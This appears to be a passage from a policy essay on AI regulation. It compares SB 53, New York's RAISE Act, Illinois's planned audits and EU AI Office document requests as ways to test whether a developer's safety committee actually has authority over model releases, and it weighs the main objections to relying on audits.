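Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, disagrees because the law has no systematic way to check compliance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that state laws are useful test beds that should inform federal policy. That is a good reason to let states keep legislating for now, since a federal copy of SB 53 that overrode state laws would stop states from trying the audits that SB 53 lacks.

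### Which outside checks would test authority

An auditor who checked only compliance would pass the hypothetical company whose chief executive announced a launch before its Safety Committee had voted. To test the committee's authority, an auditor would compare the dates of the announcement and the vote, find out when members received the test results, and interview anyone who had objected. The auditor, not the company, would also have to choose which releases to examine.

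New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a new oversight unit in the state's Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will require audits from 2028. In California, Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists AI auditing among the subjects of bills that legislators passed in 2026. One new California law, on companion chatbots for minors, requires independent child safety audits.

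| Remedy | What it examines | Does it test authority in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary yearly review | Whether the company followed its own procedures | Hardly; a signed approval would pass |
| RAISE Act | Published frameworks and compliance with them | Only if the new unit questions companies about particular decisions |
| Illinois's audits from 2028 | The developer, through an audit | Only if auditors can interview staff and read records of disputed releases |
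| California's 2026 auditor law | The auditors | Not directly, though better auditors would make any audit more credible |
| AI Office requests for documents | Anything needed to show compliance with Article 55 | Yes, if it requests the file on a disputed decision |

The most promising remedy on this list is a request from the AI Office. It needs no new law, but the AI Office cannot examine every release this way. Illinois's audits could be more regular, but an audit that covers only whether the company followed its framework would mostly check paperwork.

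Gallagher makes the most persuasive argument against relying on audits, that they are only as good as the standard the auditor applies. Gallagher thinks an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. A favourable report on an undemanding framework could leave the public worse informed than no report. Audits would also give companies more reason to write vaguely.

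Audits have practical problems as well. The company usually pays the auditor. Managers who know an outsider will read the minutes may settle their arguments by phone. A yearly audit would come months after some releases, and an auditor might need access to test results that the company has good security reasons to protect. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has argued that prescribing so little is a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards.

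These objections count more against detailed technical audits than against a narrow check on who decides. Methods for measuring a model's hacking skills may be out of date within a year, but it will still matter whether anyone refused a release and what happened next. Finance also has a way to stop companies from writing the standard themselves. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit supervised by the SEC, writes American accounting rules. For AI, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such body exists yet. The first one could begin by requiring every developer to name the person who can refuse a release and keep a record of each refusal, which an auditor could check without evaluating a model.
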